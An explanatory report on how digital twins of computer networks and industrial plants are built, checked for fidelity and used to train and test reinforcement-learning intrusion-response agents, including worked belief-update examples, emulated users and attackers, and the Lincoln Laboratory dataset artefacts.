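# Digital Twins for Testing Autonomous Security and Control Systems: How They Are Built, How Closely They Must Match, and How They Are Checked

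## What a digital twin is and why agents are tested in one

A digital twin is a virtual counterpart of one particular system, such as a company's computer network, a water-treatment plant or a jet engine. Engineers build it from data about that system and try to keep the two matched as the system changes. An ordinary simulation usually represents a type of thing, such as a generic engine, whereas a twin represents the engine with a given serial number. The idea goes back to the spacecraft simulators that NASA ran in the 1960s. After an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 in 1970, engineers on the ground reset their simulators to match the damaged craft and used them to look for a way to bring the crew home. *Digital Twins in Security Operations* (Empl, Koch and colleagues, 2025) treats this as an early form of twin. The first written definition appeared in a 2010 NASA roadmap, according to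 *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling & Simulation in Digital Twins* (Zech and David, 2026).

Researchers in computer security and industrial control use digital twins to train and test autonomous agents. An agent is a program that observes a system and chooses actions without a person deciding each one. On a company network, it might cut off a server that looks infected or send suspicious traffic to a decoy. The live network or plant where the agent will eventually work is called the target system. Mistakes there are expensive and learning is slow, so the agent learns on the twin, a replica of the target system. The value of what it learns depends on how well the twin represents the target.

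### Models, shadows and twins

*Security and Trust Considerations for Digital Twin Technology* (Voas, Mell and colleagues, 2025), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, found no consensus among existing definitions of a digital twin. It quotes the Digital Twin Consortium, an industry body, which defines a twin as a virtual representation "synchronized at a specified frequency and fidelity". The US National Academies give a stricter definition in *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024), which requires that data from the physical counterpart keep updating the twin, that the twin be able to predict, and that information flow in both directions. The National Academies committee also heard in several of its sessions that publicity about twins outweighs the evidence of success.

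A common classification, which Zech and David take from Kritzinger and colleagues, sorts virtual copies of physical systems by how data flow between the two. In a digital model, people transfer the data by hand. In a digital shadow, data flow automatically from the physical system to the virtual copy, but nothing flows back. In a digital twin in the strict sense, the virtual copy can also act on the physical system. The term is also used more loosely. *Mathematical Modeling of a Cognitive Continuum Digital Shadow for Large-Scale, Cross-Facility Workflows* (2026), for example, uses "twin" for a virtual copy that is very unlikely ever to control the real facilities because of security concerns, which makes it a shadow under this classification.

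Security researchers use the term "digital twin" even more broadly. Eckhart, Ekelhart and colleagues (2023), in *Security-Enhancing Digital Twins*, point out that security testing may require a twin with no connection to the plant, so that an attack in the replica cannot disturb real operations. Testers can still start such a twin from a state recorded from the real system, but by Kritzinger's test it is a digital model.

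The target system may not exist yet. Eckhart and colleagues and Empl and colleagues both count replicas of systems that exist only as designs as digital twins. Engineers use these replicas to find security flaws before anyone builds the plant. Hammar (2026) describes CSLE, a research platform that generates a replica from a configuration file listing the target system's components, network topology and services. A result "in a digital twin" may therefore concern a synchronised copy of a working network or a set of virtual machines that follow a specification. When no real system exists, engineers can instead compare the replica with what Eckhart and colleagues call a fidelity referent, a description of what is known about the system. A mistake in that description can go unnoticed until someone builds the plant.

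### Emulation and simulation

An emulation mimics the inner workings of a system closely enough to take its place in a test, while a simulation models the system's behaviour for analysis. An emulated twin of a computer network runs the real software and configuration on virtual machines, on emulated controllers or in containers (isolated packages that include a program and everything it needs to run). An attack on it is a real exploit, and whether it succeeds depends on how the targeted program behaves. A simulation represents a server as a few variables. CybORG, a widely used training environment for network defence, has a simulation mode in which an "exploit" changes a variable from clean to compromised, under rules that someone had to write. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) gives low resource use, simplicity and ease of scaling as the reasons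 for choosing this mode.

Hammar reports that a single attack or defensive reconfiguration can take several minutes in an emulated twin, while the same step takes milliseconds in a mathematical model. Ten thousand actions would take about three weeks at three minutes each, but only half a minute at three milliseconds each.

Many projects keep both because of this difference in speed. They collect realistic measurements from the emulated twin and use them to estimate the parameters of a mathematical model. This process is called system identification, and the result is an identified model. The agent then learns in this fast model and is tested in the slower emulated twin.

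### Why agents do not learn on live systems

Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score, and gradually shifts towards actions that score well. Hammar notes that an agent usually needs thousands of actions before it performs well. On an operational network, each action takes real time and can interrupt services people depend on. An untrained agent has not yet learned to cut off an infected server rather than a healthy one. It also needs attacks to practise against, which on a live network means either waiting for real ones or having colleagues repeatedly break into production machines.

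Testing on a live system is even riskier in industrial plants. Factories, power grids and waterworks run on operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that operate physical processes. Programmable logic controllers do much of this work. These small, rugged computers continuously read sensors, run a control program and set valves, motors and heaters. Stuxnet, the best-known malware to target such controllers, altered their logic so that centrifuges ran incorrectly while the operators saw nothing wrong. Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas (2026), in *Cybersecurity Digital Twins for Industrial Systems*, note that many live plants depend on old equipment that cannot tolerate simulated attacks, intrusive tests or even active scanning.

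A less obvious obstacle to testing on a live network is scoring the agent. If the agent loses points whenever an intruder controls a server, the experimenters have to know when that happens, which is what the defenders are trying to find out. In a replica, the experimenters launch the attack themselves, so they can look up which servers the intruder controls and when.

### The decision problem

The system's state at any moment includes which servers an intruder controls and which services are running. The agent sees this state only indirectly, through observations. These often come from an intrusion detection system, which is software that watches traffic or machines and raises an alert when something resembles an attack. The agent chooses an action based on what it has observed, and receives a reward, a number that depends on the action and the state and may be negative. The rule that turns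 observations into actions is the agent's strategy, which much of the literature calls a policy. The same scheme applies in a plant, where the states are tank levels, the observations are sensor readings and the actions are changes to a valve setting.

The simplest mathematical form is the Markov decision process, in which the agent does see the state. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $f(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$, a reward $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the system got there. A strategy $\pi$ is optimal if it maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards over the $T$ steps of a run:

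$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\, r(s_1, a_1) + \gamma\, r(s_2, a_2) + \gamma^2\, r(s_3, a_3) + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}\, r(s_T, a_T) \,\big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards and penalties count. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty a hundred steps away counts about 37 percent as much as the same penalty now.

Network defence rarely fits this form, because the state is hidden. Hammar (2024), in *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, a doctoral thesis, shows alert counts from a testbed in which the detection systems raised many false alarms in normal operation, and in which the number of alerts rose and fell with the number of legitimate users. The partially observed Markov decision process covers such cases. It adds a set of possible observations and an observation function $z(o \mid s)$, the probability of each observation $o$ given the true state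 $s$. The agent can then keep a belief $b_t(s)$, its probability for each hidden state, and revise it at every step by Bayes' rule:

$$b_t(s) \propto z(o_t \mid s) \sum_{s'} b_{t-1}(s')\, f(s \mid s', a_{t-1})$$

The sum applies the system's dynamics to the old belief to predict the probability of each state, and the factor in front reweights each prediction by how likely the new observation is in that state.

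Suppose a server is either clean or compromised, and an agent starts with a 1 percent belief that it is compromised. The detection system raises an alert in 90 percent of time steps on a compromised server and in 10 percent on a clean one. If the server's state doesn't change between alerts, one alert raises the belief to about 8 percent, a second to 45 percent and a third to 88 percent. Suppose also that the agent receives rewards like the examples in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026): −2 when a host is compromised, −1 for restoring it and +0.1 for leaving things alone. Waiting then earns $0.1 - 2b$ on average, where $b$ is the belief in a compromise, and restoring earns −1 if it works at once. An agent that looked only one step ahead would restore the server when $b$ exceeds 0.55, which happens at the third alert. An agent that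 also considers future rewards has a lower threshold, because it loses another 2 points at every later step if the intruder remains.

In a finite problem of this kind, the belief contains everything in the agent's history that is relevant to the best choice. But the belief can take infinitely many values, and finding the optimal strategy is PSPACE-hard in general, which means no efficient method is known. Researchers therefore use large numbers of simulated runs to find good approximations.

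The attacker's behaviour is part of the transition function, the rule for how the environment changes after each action the agent takes. Hicks and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 25 specialists in November 2025, count everything except the defending agent as part of the environment, including ordinary users and adversaries. They note that most training environments so far use attackers with a fixed strategy. If the attacker adapts to the defence, the transition function changes too, and the problem becomes a game between two players.

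### From specification to deployment

The functions $f$ and $z$ have to come from somewhere, and for most real networks they are too complicated to write down from first principles. Hammar sets out a procedure in seven steps that gets them from a replica:

1. Specify the target system.
2. Build an emulated twin from the specification.
3. Run attacks and defensive responses in the twin, and record its measurements and logs.
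4. Identify a mathematical model from those records.
5. Train a strategy by simulating the model.
6. Run the strategy in the twin, feeding it the twin's measurements in real time and carrying out the actions it prescribes.
7. Deploy the strategy on the target system if the results satisfy; otherwise collect more data, update the model and train again.

The records in step 3 come from the twin, so the identified model describes the target only as far as the twin matches it. Step 6 tests the transfer from the identified model to the emulated twin. The transfer from the twin to the live system happens in step 7, and the CSLE experiments do not include that step. Their results hold for what Hammar calls "an environment that approximates an operational system". Predicting how the agent will behave in use from a good test score requires a further argument, which the procedure does not provide.

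Other projects vary the sequence. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes a shorter route in which the simulator works from a formal description of the network and inventory data. The trained agent then moves to a virtualised network with attackers and neutral users, where an interface translates real events into the agent's vocabulary and the agent's choices into commands. A twin with a live data link can also collect new samples from the physical system when the agent reaches a situation for which the simulator has no valid data, as Liu and David (2025) point out in *AI Simulation by Digital Twins*, a survey of 22 studies.

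### Training an agent and judging one

Fidelity is how closely a twin reproduces the target system in the respects that matter for a stated use. The National Academies likewise ask for a twin that is "fit for purpose" rather than the most detailed one. Eckhart and colleagues divide fidelity into parts, including completeness (how much of the system the twin covers), level of abstraction, accuracy and timing. They argue that an abstract model may be enough to identify attack paths, but that predicting an intruder's next move during an incident requires detailed emulation. Extra detail can even make intrusion detection worse, because a less detailed twin may be less sensitive to noise and lose synchronization with the plant less often.

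The transfer gap is the difference in an agent's performance between the environment where it was trained or tested and the one where it is used. It can be large even between two artificial environments. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) cites success rates as low as 66 percent for agents that moved from simulation to emulation. Hicks and colleagues trace such losses to the replica itself, with its hosts, users and attackers, and to the way the network is translated into a decision problem. Even a perfect replica does not prevent errors in that translation. For example, if the programmers let the agent read from the simulator's memory whether a host is compromised, it will learn to rely on information that no real monitoring tool can provide.

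The fidelity developers need depends on whether they are training an agent or judging it. Training needs speed and variety, and it tolerates considerable error as long as the model still ranks the better action higher. In the single-server example, the one-step agent waits after two alerts and restores after three at any false-alert rate between about 9 and 18 percent, so training with the wrong rate in that range would still produce the right strategy.

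A test of that strategy is much more sensitive to the false-alert rate than the strategy is. At a rate of 10 percent, a clean server produces three alerts in a row once in a thousand sets of three steps. At 18 percent, it does so nearly six times as often. A replica with the 10 percent rate would therefore understate needless restorations almost sixfold for a network with the 18 percent rate, even though the strategy was correct for both.

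Evaluating an agent also requires some things that training can sometimes omit. Hicks and colleagues warn that an agent trained without realistic users may learn to defend the network by disrupting normal traffic, and that its average reward will not show this disruption if the reward function ignores it. They recommend directly measuring which hosts are attacked and where the agent intervenes, and repeating the training with different random seeds to see how much results vary by chance.

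Another concern is artefacts, quirks of a simulator that an agent can exploit but that the real network lacks. An agent that has learned to exploit a quirk can pass tests in any environment that shares it, so it is better to test the agent in a separate, more faithful environment. The seven-step procedure only partly provides such an environment. The emulated twin can expose errors introduced during identification, but it also supplied the data for the model, so a fault in the twin can go unnoticed in both training and testing.

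The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory backed a set of environments at several levels of fidelity. Yawning Titan is an abstract simulator for quick experiments, PrimAITE is a more detailed simulator, and PalisAIDE runs on virtual machines and hardware. One aim was to train agents in PrimAITE and then move them to PalisAIDE. This had some success after considerable engineering work.

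## Building a running replica of a network or plant

An emulated twin starts as a description of the machines in the target system, the software each one runs and how they connect. Engineers turn this description into running virtual machines or containers, join them with virtual links, and add programs that simulate users and attackers.

### What goes in

Most organisations already have part of the description needed to build a replica. They usually have an inventory of their devices, but it tends to have gaps. Configuration files are better evidence because the equipment runs on them. *Crescent* (Gao, Abhashkumar and colleagues, 2024) describes an emulator at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, that copies configuration files from production network switches and adapts them to the virtual switches that manufacturers supply. These virtual switches run the manufacturer's real software but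 differ from the hardware in some ways. For example, a few allow only ten network ports.

A machine snapshot, a saved copy of a server's disk and sometimes its memory, carries the most detail. Engineers can start it as a virtual machine and get the same software versions, settings and data as the original. They also get its passwords, keys and customer records, so the copy needs as much protection as the server. It also needs to be isolated, or it may keep doing the original's jobs, such as sending mail or writing to a shared database. A programmable logic controller is harder to copy this way because its software usually runs only on the manufacturer's hardware.

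Recorded traffic helps when the documents are missing or out of date. *A Digital Twin System for Replaying Cyber Mission Data* (Petersen, Shaffer and colleagues) describes a 2022 prototype from the US Naval Postgraduate School that reads a traffic monitor's logs and writes a specification file for a replica. The prototype identifies the machines at each end of a connection but not the routers and switches between them, which would require other kinds of data. The part that would build the network from the file was unfinished.

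### Mapping a network without touching it

The quickest way to find out what is on a network is active scanning, in which a program sends test packets to every address and records the replies. Scans can crash old industrial equipment, so organisations often confine them to weekly or monthly maintenance windows, and the network map goes out of date between scans. NotLine, the system described in *Simulation-powered cybersecurity* (Baiardi and Sammartino, 2026), maps the network without active scanning by reading the copy of traffic that a switch sends to a monitoring port.

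NotLine's probes keep only packet headers and a few unencrypted fields, which cuts the volume of data about a thousandfold. Much of the useful information comes from housekeeping messages, in which devices request a network address, look up a neighbour or announce a service such as printing. NotLine aligns the timestamps of these records, merges duplicates and links the different names of the same device. For example, the message that assigns a device its network address also contains its hardware address, so NotLine can link the two. Operating systems differ slightly in how they fill in packet headers and open encrypted connections, so NotLine can infer which one a device probably runs. It then looks up that operating system in public databases of known vulnerabilities.

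The result is a graph in which each node is a device, listed with its probable software, its known vulnerabilities and the time NotLine last detected it. Each edge links two devices that communicated and records the protocol, frequency, data volume and delay. Another program runs thousands of simulated intrusions over the graph to find the routes an attacker would probably take. Baiardi and Sammartino call the graph a security twin, but no machines run in it. To build an emulated twin, engineers would still have to choose and configure a software image for every node.

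Baiardi and Sammartino tried NotLine in a university department for 42 days and then scanned the network actively to check the result. NotLine had found 99.93 percent of the active devices. They describe the speed of discovery with a curve for the number of devices still missing after $t$ days:

$$M(t) = 100\,e^{-3t} + 25\,e^{-0.2t}$$

The first term represents devices that communicate often, such as workstations, and the second represents those that communicate rarely, such as printers and backup storage. According to this curve, NotLine finds 80 percent of the devices in one day, 86 percent in two, 93 percent in five and 95 percent in seven. Baiardi and Sammartino consider the twin converged after five days, although coverage is then still below their usual 95 percent threshold for issuing recommendations. The curve also explains only about three quarters of the variation in the data. It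 implies a total of 125 devices, and missing one would lower coverage to 99.2 percent, so the 99.93 percent figure must rest on a different count.

Even a coverage figure near 100 percent leaves out any device that neither answers a scan nor sends traffic past the monitoring port. The figure also doesn't measure how much is known about what is on each device, which matters to an intruder. A service that nobody used during the six weeks may leave no trace in the traffic, but an intruder could connect to it. Packet headers do not show which accounts exist, which passwords are weak or what files a server holds. Baiardi and Sammartino expect slower discovery in industrial networks, where devices send less traffic and avoiding scans matters most.

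They also tried two of the predicted attack routes on the live network, under controlled conditions, and both worked. This is good evidence that those two routes are real, but it can't be used to estimate how many real routes are missing from the graph.

### From a specification to running machines

Hammar's platform, CSLE, turns each host in its configuration file into a container. Linux limits each container's processor time and memory so that one busy host cannot take resources that the others on the same physical server need. The switches are also containers, and they run a program that forwards packets as a hardware switch or router would.

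Containers start quickly and need little memory, but all the containers on a physical server share its kernel, the core of the operating system. If the specification lists a host as an old release of Debian Linux, its container runs that release's programs on a newer kernel. An attack on an outdated web server therefore works as it would on the real machine, but an attack on a flaw in the old kernel does not. Virtual machines avoid this problem because each has its own kernel, but they use more memory.

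Virtual links join the containers, and the Linux kernel module NetEm delays, drops or reorders packets on these links to imitate a real network. By default, links between servers inside the twin carry 1 Gbit/s in each direction and lose no packets. External links carry 100 Mbit/s and lose 0.1 percent of packets, with random bursts in which the loss rises to 1 percent. Hammar bases these values on measurements of enterprise and wide-area networks, citing studies from 1997 and 2002. They are reasonable defaults, but a twin of a particular network needs measurements from that network.

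The loss rate has a large effect on traffic. TCP, the protocol that carries most file transfers, traditionally slows down whenever it detects a lost packet. A standard approximation for the speed of one long transfer, where $p$ is the share of packets lost, is

$$\text{speed} \approx \frac{1.22 \times \text{packet size}}{\text{round-trip time} \times \sqrt{p}}$$

With packets of 1,460 bytes and a round trip of 50 milliseconds, throughput is about 9 Mbit/s at a loss rate of 0.1 percent and just under 3 Mbit/s at 1 percent. An agent that watches traffic volumes for signs of data theft would therefore see quite different volumes on the two links, even if the thief did the same thing on both.

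*A Lightweight, Open-Source Network Digital Twin Blueprint for IoT-Edge Environments* (do Amaral and Sofia, 2026) gives a simple way to set such values from measurements of the real link. The delay in each direction is half the median round-trip time, the variation in delay is the spread of the middle half of the measurements, the loss is the observed rate, and the speed limit is the median throughput. The resulting link behaves like the real one under a single set of conditions and does not change when the real network gets busier. It also leaves out how wireless devices compete for airtime, which needs a more detailed emulation. The emulation software can add errors too. In the type of container network that do Amaral and Sofia use, full-size packets could use up the speed limiter's allowance before they left the container, so throughput fell far below the configured limit.

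CSLE also installs two small programs on every emulated device. One carries out commands, such as restarting a service or changing a configuration. The other sends measurements to a central stream, which the security strategy uses as input. Hammar and Stadler's earlier description of the system, *Digital Twins for Security Automation*, reports thousands of measurements per time step. Monitoring takes about 6 percent of processor capacity and 1 percent of memory. An agent that depends on these measurements would need similar programs on the real servers, whose owners might object to the extra load or be unable to install them.

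Hammar measured the platform's performance on twins of 31 and 64 hosts, which ran on a server with 24 processor cores and 768 GB of memory. The smaller twin represents an organisation's network behind a public gateway, with services such as web, mail, file transfer and databases. Eleven of its hosts have a deliberate weakness, either a guessable password or a known software flaw. The larger twin has separate zones for public-facing servers, research and administration, along with decoy machines.

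Where the designer puts the weaknesses largely determines which routes an intruder can take. The physical server also affects the results. Processor use rose in both twins as more clients arrived. If the server runs short of capacity, emulated hosts will respond slowly for reasons unrelated to the target system.

### A replica of a small industrial plant

Industrial replicas need controllers and a physical process as well as ordinary computers. Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, built one at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. It follows a common reference layout for industrial networks, with four subnets:

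- The enterprise subnet contains office clients. The attacker already has a foothold here when an experiment begins.
- The supervisory subnet contains three hosts. Two display the process to operators and accept their commands, and the third is an engineering workstation.
- The control subnet contains two emulated programmable logic controllers.
- The physical subnet contains two simulated water tanks.

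Every component runs in a container. The controllers use OpenPLC, an open-source program that executes the same kind of control logic as a hardware controller. Programs stand in for the tanks, pumps and water, and exchange readings and commands with the controllers. Most of this communication uses Modbus TCP, a common industrial protocol that lets one device read or set numbered values on another. Basic Modbus has no passwords, so a controller will usually accept commands from any machine that can reach it. An intruder who takes over a supervisory host can therefore send the controllers the same commands an operator can.

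A router with firewall rules connects the subnets, and a monitoring system receives a copy of the traffic from the switch. Every 30 seconds, the monitoring system gives the defending agent six packet counts: one for traffic between the subnets, one for each supervisory host and one for each controller. The agent can do nothing, reset one supervisory host, reset one tank process, or reset everything. A reset gives the component a new network address and new login details, which shuts out an intruder. The replica then has to send the new address to every machine that needs it, so that the operators' displays keep contact with the controller.

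Le and Stadler generate three kinds of normal traffic. Office clients use services on the supervisory hosts, the operators' displays regularly read values from the controllers and issue routine commands, and a simulated engineer does occasional maintenance. Their attacks fall into five categories: scanning the network, scanning a host, breaking into it, inspecting it to learn how it controls the process, and tampering with the process. They vary the settings of the attack commands so that repeating an action does not always produce the same traffic.

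Since the replica runs real programs, it runs in real time. Le and Stadler spent 14 days recording 40,000 periods of 30 seconds to estimate a model of what the defender observes.

The replica is simpler than a working plant. OpenPLC lacks the peculiarities of manufacturers' own controller software. Le and Stadler also do not yet restrict the defender's actions for operational safety, although resetting a controller at the wrong moment could cause damage in a real plant. They plan further tests on an industrial testbed with a company.

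### Where to cut the network

Emulating an entire large network is expensive, so engineers often emulate part of it and replace the rest with something simpler. The emulated part will behave as it would in the full network only if it receives the right traffic and messages across the boundary between the two.

*CrystalNet* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2017), developed at Microsoft, runs manufacturers' real switch software so that operators can rehearse a change before they make it on the live network. Emulating Microsoft's largest data centre cost about $100 an hour, while emulating a well-chosen part of a data centre cost about $2. At the edge of the emulated part, CrystalNet places stand-ins that repeat routing messages from the real neighbours but do not react to anything.

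Suppose switches A and B are inside the emulated part and connect to switch C outside it. If A loses its route to a group of servers, it sends an update to C, which sends one to B, and B may then reroute its traffic. If a recording replaces C, B never receives the update and the emulation gives the wrong result. A boundary is safe for such a test when no effect of a change can leave the emulated part and come back in.

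The same condition can be written for any replica. Let $x_t$ be the state of the emulated part at time $t$, $a_t$ the action under test, and $u_t$ everything that arrives across the boundary. Let $y_t$ be what the emulated part sends out, and $w_t$ the events outside that have nothing to do with it. In the whole system,

$$x_{t+1} = F(x_t, a_t, u_t), \qquad u_t = G(w_t, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A recording contains the values of $u_t$ from one past run. It is valid for a new series of actions only if $G$ would produce the same values given the outgoing messages those actions cause.

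In Microsoft's case, routing rules help meet this condition. Large networks exchange routes using a protocol called BGP, in which each announcement lists the numbers of the networks it has passed through. A network normally discards an announcement that already lists its own number, so routing information rarely returns to where it started. CrystalNet's method for finding a small safe boundary assumes that operators seldom remove or rewrite entries in these lists.

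ByteDance's operators do so frequently. Gao and colleagues examined about three years of network incidents and linked this practice to 15 percent of them. Many incidents also involved more than one data centre, but CrystalNet's method extends the emulated part mainly upwards, from the switches near the servers towards the core of the network. Gao and colleagues estimate that the method could have missed about 60 percent of the incidents caused by network changes. These percentages come from a few dozen cases at one company, but they show that a boundary that is safe for one network may be unsafe for another.

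ByteDance emulated all of its core devices, where over 90 percent of the change-related incidents had occurred, and a small sample of the others. Together these devices make up less than 2 percent of its equipment. The sample can represent the remaining switches only if they all have standard configurations, so ByteDance generates the configurations from templates and checks them regularly.

Gao and colleagues also found that 30 percent of the change-related incidents involved behaviour specific to a particular manufacturer's equipment, much of it undocumented. In one case, operators turned a group of connections off and on again, and the switch deleted the settings that assigned them to the group. Traffic then crowded onto a single link. A simulator written from the manual, or a generic substitute for the switch, would probably have missed this. An open-source controller in an industrial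 replica could likewise fail to reproduce behaviour specific to the plant's real controller.

CrystalNet and Crescent test changes to routing, and what happens outside their replicas depends on rules that operators can study. The boundary of a security twin is harder to manage because the people outside it react to the defender. A customer whose connection fails tries again or calls the help desk, and an intruder whose address is blocked switches to another. So $u_t$ depends heavily on what the defender has done, and recorded traffic can't show how people would react to a defence that had not yet been tried. Replicas therefore use programs that can respond to the defender to simulate users and attackers.

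### Emulated users and attackers

CSLE's clients are small programs that connect to the emulated servers and use their services. Four settings describe them: how often new clients arrive, how long they stay, which services are available, and the probability of moving from one service to another. Arrivals usually follow a Poisson process, in which new clients appear independently of one another at an average rate $\lambda$. The length of a visit follows an exponential distribution with mean $\mu$, so that most visits are short and a few are long. Once the twin has run for a while, the number of clients present, $N$, also has a Poisson distribution:

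$$P(N = k) = \frac{(\lambda\mu)^k e^{-\lambda\mu}}{k!}$$

In Hammar's measurements of resource use, each client chose a service at random and stayed for 60 seconds on average. If 20 clients arrive per minute, an average of 20 will be present at any time, with a standard deviation of about 4.5.

Real users are less regular. They arrive together at nine in the morning, leave for lunch and all try to log in again after a failure. Suppose a real network has the same average of 20 clients, but clients arrive at a rate of 5 per minute for half the day and 35 per minute for the other half. A defender that treats more than 35 simultaneous clients as suspicious would test well on the replica, where this would happen less than 0.1 percent of the time. On the real network, it would happen about 23 percent of the time, and the defender would raise false alarms almost half the time during the busy hours.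 Engineers can give CSLE a different arrival process, but they need records of real users to choose the right one.

Emulated users also leave out much of what people do on a network. Administrators scan their own machines, employees forget passwords, and developers run badly written scripts that flood a server with requests. Each can resemble an attack. Hammar and Stadler found that a strategy trained with their system revoked user certificates when a port scan (a search for services that accept connections) caused a spike in its measurements. That response makes sense if only intruders run port scans, but it could lock people out of their accounts in an organisation where the security team scans the network every night.

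The emulated attackers choose from a fixed list of actions. In CSLE, these include reconnaissance, password guessing and exploiting known software flaws. The attacker's strategy may depend on measurements from the twin, and Hammar also trains defenders against attackers that adapt. Le and Stadler use three attackers: one tries to reach the water tanks as quickly as possible, one explores before it tampers with anything, and one avoids components that the defender has recently reset. All of these attackers can do only what someone has programmed, and neither replica includes attackers who invent a new method, bribe an employee or wait six months before acting.

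Simulated people, both staff and attackers, are the weakest part of many replicas. An emulated web server can run the same program as the real one, so it will probably respond correctly even in situations the designers did not foresee. No such program exists for people, so designers model them with a few probabilities and a list of actions. They often have little data to check these models against, because records of real users raise privacy problems and records of successful intrusions are scarce and often incomplete.

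### The Lincoln Laboratory data

The best-known case of artificial traffic distorting security research began when DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, paid MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to compare intrusion detection systems in 1998 and 1999. The laboratory built a test network on which traffic generators imitated a small US Air Force base connected to the internet, attacked the network, and released the recorded traffic to researchers.

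According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *1999 DARPA Intrusion Detection Evaluation Dataset*, the training data covered three weeks. The first and third weeks contained no attacks, so that developers could train anomaly detectors, which learn what normal traffic looks like and flag anything different. The second week included a selection of attacks.

McHugh's *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000) acknowledged the size of the achievement but argued that some of the methods were questionable and might have biased the results. One complaint was that the laboratory had published little about how it validated the data, so other researchers had no good way to tell whether the traffic resembled that of a real base. KDnuggets (2007), a data-mining newsletter, pointed out that data rates were also far below those of a real medium-sized network.

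Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratories Evaluation Data*, compared the simulated traffic with real traffic from a university department's server. They found signs of simulation artefacts that could let a detector catch some new attacks. The clearest example is the time to live, a counter in every packet. The sender sets it, often to 128 or 255, and each router lowers it by one so that lost packets do not circulate forever. KDnuggets reports that in the Lincoln data, the counter stood at 126 or 253 in all the malicious packets and at 127 or 254 in almost all the harmless ones. These values suggest that the attack traffic had passed through one more router than the normal traffic.

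A detector could therefore catch every attack with a rule based on this number alone. The rule would be worthless elsewhere, because the counter depends on the sender's operating system and distance, not on whether the sender is attacking. A learning program would still adopt the rule and score very well in the test.

The artificial users caused a subtler problem, because properties such as the addresses of remote machines and the optional settings in packet headers took fewer different values than they do in real traffic. An anomaly detector trained on the attack-free weeks would treat only a narrow range of values as normal. Attacks stood out easily in this data and harmless traffic rarely did, so the detector could look better than it was at both catching attacks and avoiding false alarms. On a real network, new addresses and unusual settings turn up all the time, and the same detector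 would raise many more false alarms.

Researchers went on using the data after these critiques, along with a popular competition dataset derived from it, because they had little else.

Agents trained in current twins can pick up the same kind of false clue. In Le and Stadler's twin, all attacks come from one dedicated container, much as the Lincoln attacks seem to have come from a separate part of the test network. The agent sees only packet counts, so it cannot read header values, but it could still learn to treat any traffic above the usual generated amount as hostile. Designers can look for such clues by training a simple classifier on details that should be unrelated to intent, such as the time-to-live counter. If the classifier can tell attacks from normal traffic, an agent that sees the same details could learn to do so too.

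## Estimating a security model from logs

An agent can't train on the logs that an emulated twin produces. A program that simulates an intrusion needs the transition function $f$ and the observation function $z$ from the decision problem. System identification estimates both from recorded runs. Hammar does this for a task called flow control, which is small enough to follow from the logs to the finished model.

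### The flow-control problem

Flow control takes place on the 31-host network, where clients and intruders enter through the same public gateway. The defender has to decide when to take measures that stop an intrusion but also disturb the clients. Time runs in steps of 30 seconds. The hidden state is 0 when there is no intrusion and 1 when one is under way. In each step without an intrusion, one begins with probability $p = 0.01$, and it then lasts until the defender has taken its final measure:

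$$f(1 \mid 0) = p, \qquad f(0 \mid 0) = 1 - p, \qquad f(1 \mid 1) = 1$$

The average wait for an intrusion is $1/p = 100$ steps, or 50 minutes, and the chance of one within the first hour is about 70 percent. Few real networks are broken into this often. Hammar set the twin's attacker to start at this rate and used the same value in the model, so $p$ is an experimental setting rather than an estimate.

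In Hammar's thesis, the defender can take up to three measures in a fixed order: revoke user certificates, drop traffic from addresses the detection system has flagged, and block the gateway to everyone. The defender chooses only when to take the next measure, which makes this an optimal stopping problem.

The rewards encourage the defender to keep the service running until an intruder arrives. In one of the thesis's examples, the defender can take only one measure, which ends the run. The defender earns 1 point for each step it waits without an intrusion and loses 0.1 points for each step it waits during one. Taking the measure earns 1 point if an intruder is present and nothing otherwise. A defender that acts when there is no intruder gives up about 100 points on average, because the service would have run for another 100 steps. This equals the loss from leaving an intruder alone for about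 1,000 steps.

The thesis also proves that an optimal strategy can be based on thresholds. With one measure, the defender acts when its belief in an intrusion reaches a threshold. With several, each measure has its own threshold, at least as high as the one before, so the defender can revoke certificates on weaker evidence than it needs to block the gateway. The proof for several measures requires that the ratio $z(o \mid 1)/z(o \mid 0)$ never fall as the alert count $o$ rises, which means that more alerts are never weaker evidence of an intrusion. Hammar considers this reasonable given the distributions measured in the twin.

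The strategy therefore needs no more than three thresholds and a belief. Computing the belief requires $z$, which has to come from the logs.

### From log lines to counts

Hammar gives the example of an attacker who guesses passwords for SSH, a standard protocol for remote login. The server logs each failed attempt with its time, account name and source address. Snort, an open-source intrusion detection system on the same part of the network, checks the traffic against its rules and writes alerts, each with a priority. The twin's monitoring programs collect both kinds of record. At the end of each interval, another program counts the severe alerts, the warnings and the login attempts. An interval that covers the attack might give $(1, 9, 4)$.

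The agent observes only these three numbers. They leave out which server the attacker tried, where the attempts came from and the order of events. Four failed logins to one administrator account look the same as four employees each failing to log in once because of a mistyped password. The twin records thousands of measurements per step, and a designer could pass more of them to the agent, but each additional number multiplies the possible observations, so the model needs more data.

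### Counting how often each observation occurs

The simplest way to estimate $z$ is to count. Because the experimenters start the attacks themselves, they can label every interval as normal or as part of an intrusion. The estimated probability of an observation is then its share of the intervals with the same label:

$$\hat z(o \mid s) = \frac{\text{number of intervals in state } s \text{ with observation } o}{\text{number of intervals in state } s}$$

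Statisticians call this the empirical distribution. Hammar computed it from 21,000 samples of 30 seconds each, or just over a week of running time. High counts are more common during intrusions, but the distributions for intrusion and normal operation overlap, so a single interval is seldom enough to tell whether an intruder is present. The agent has to combine evidence over time.

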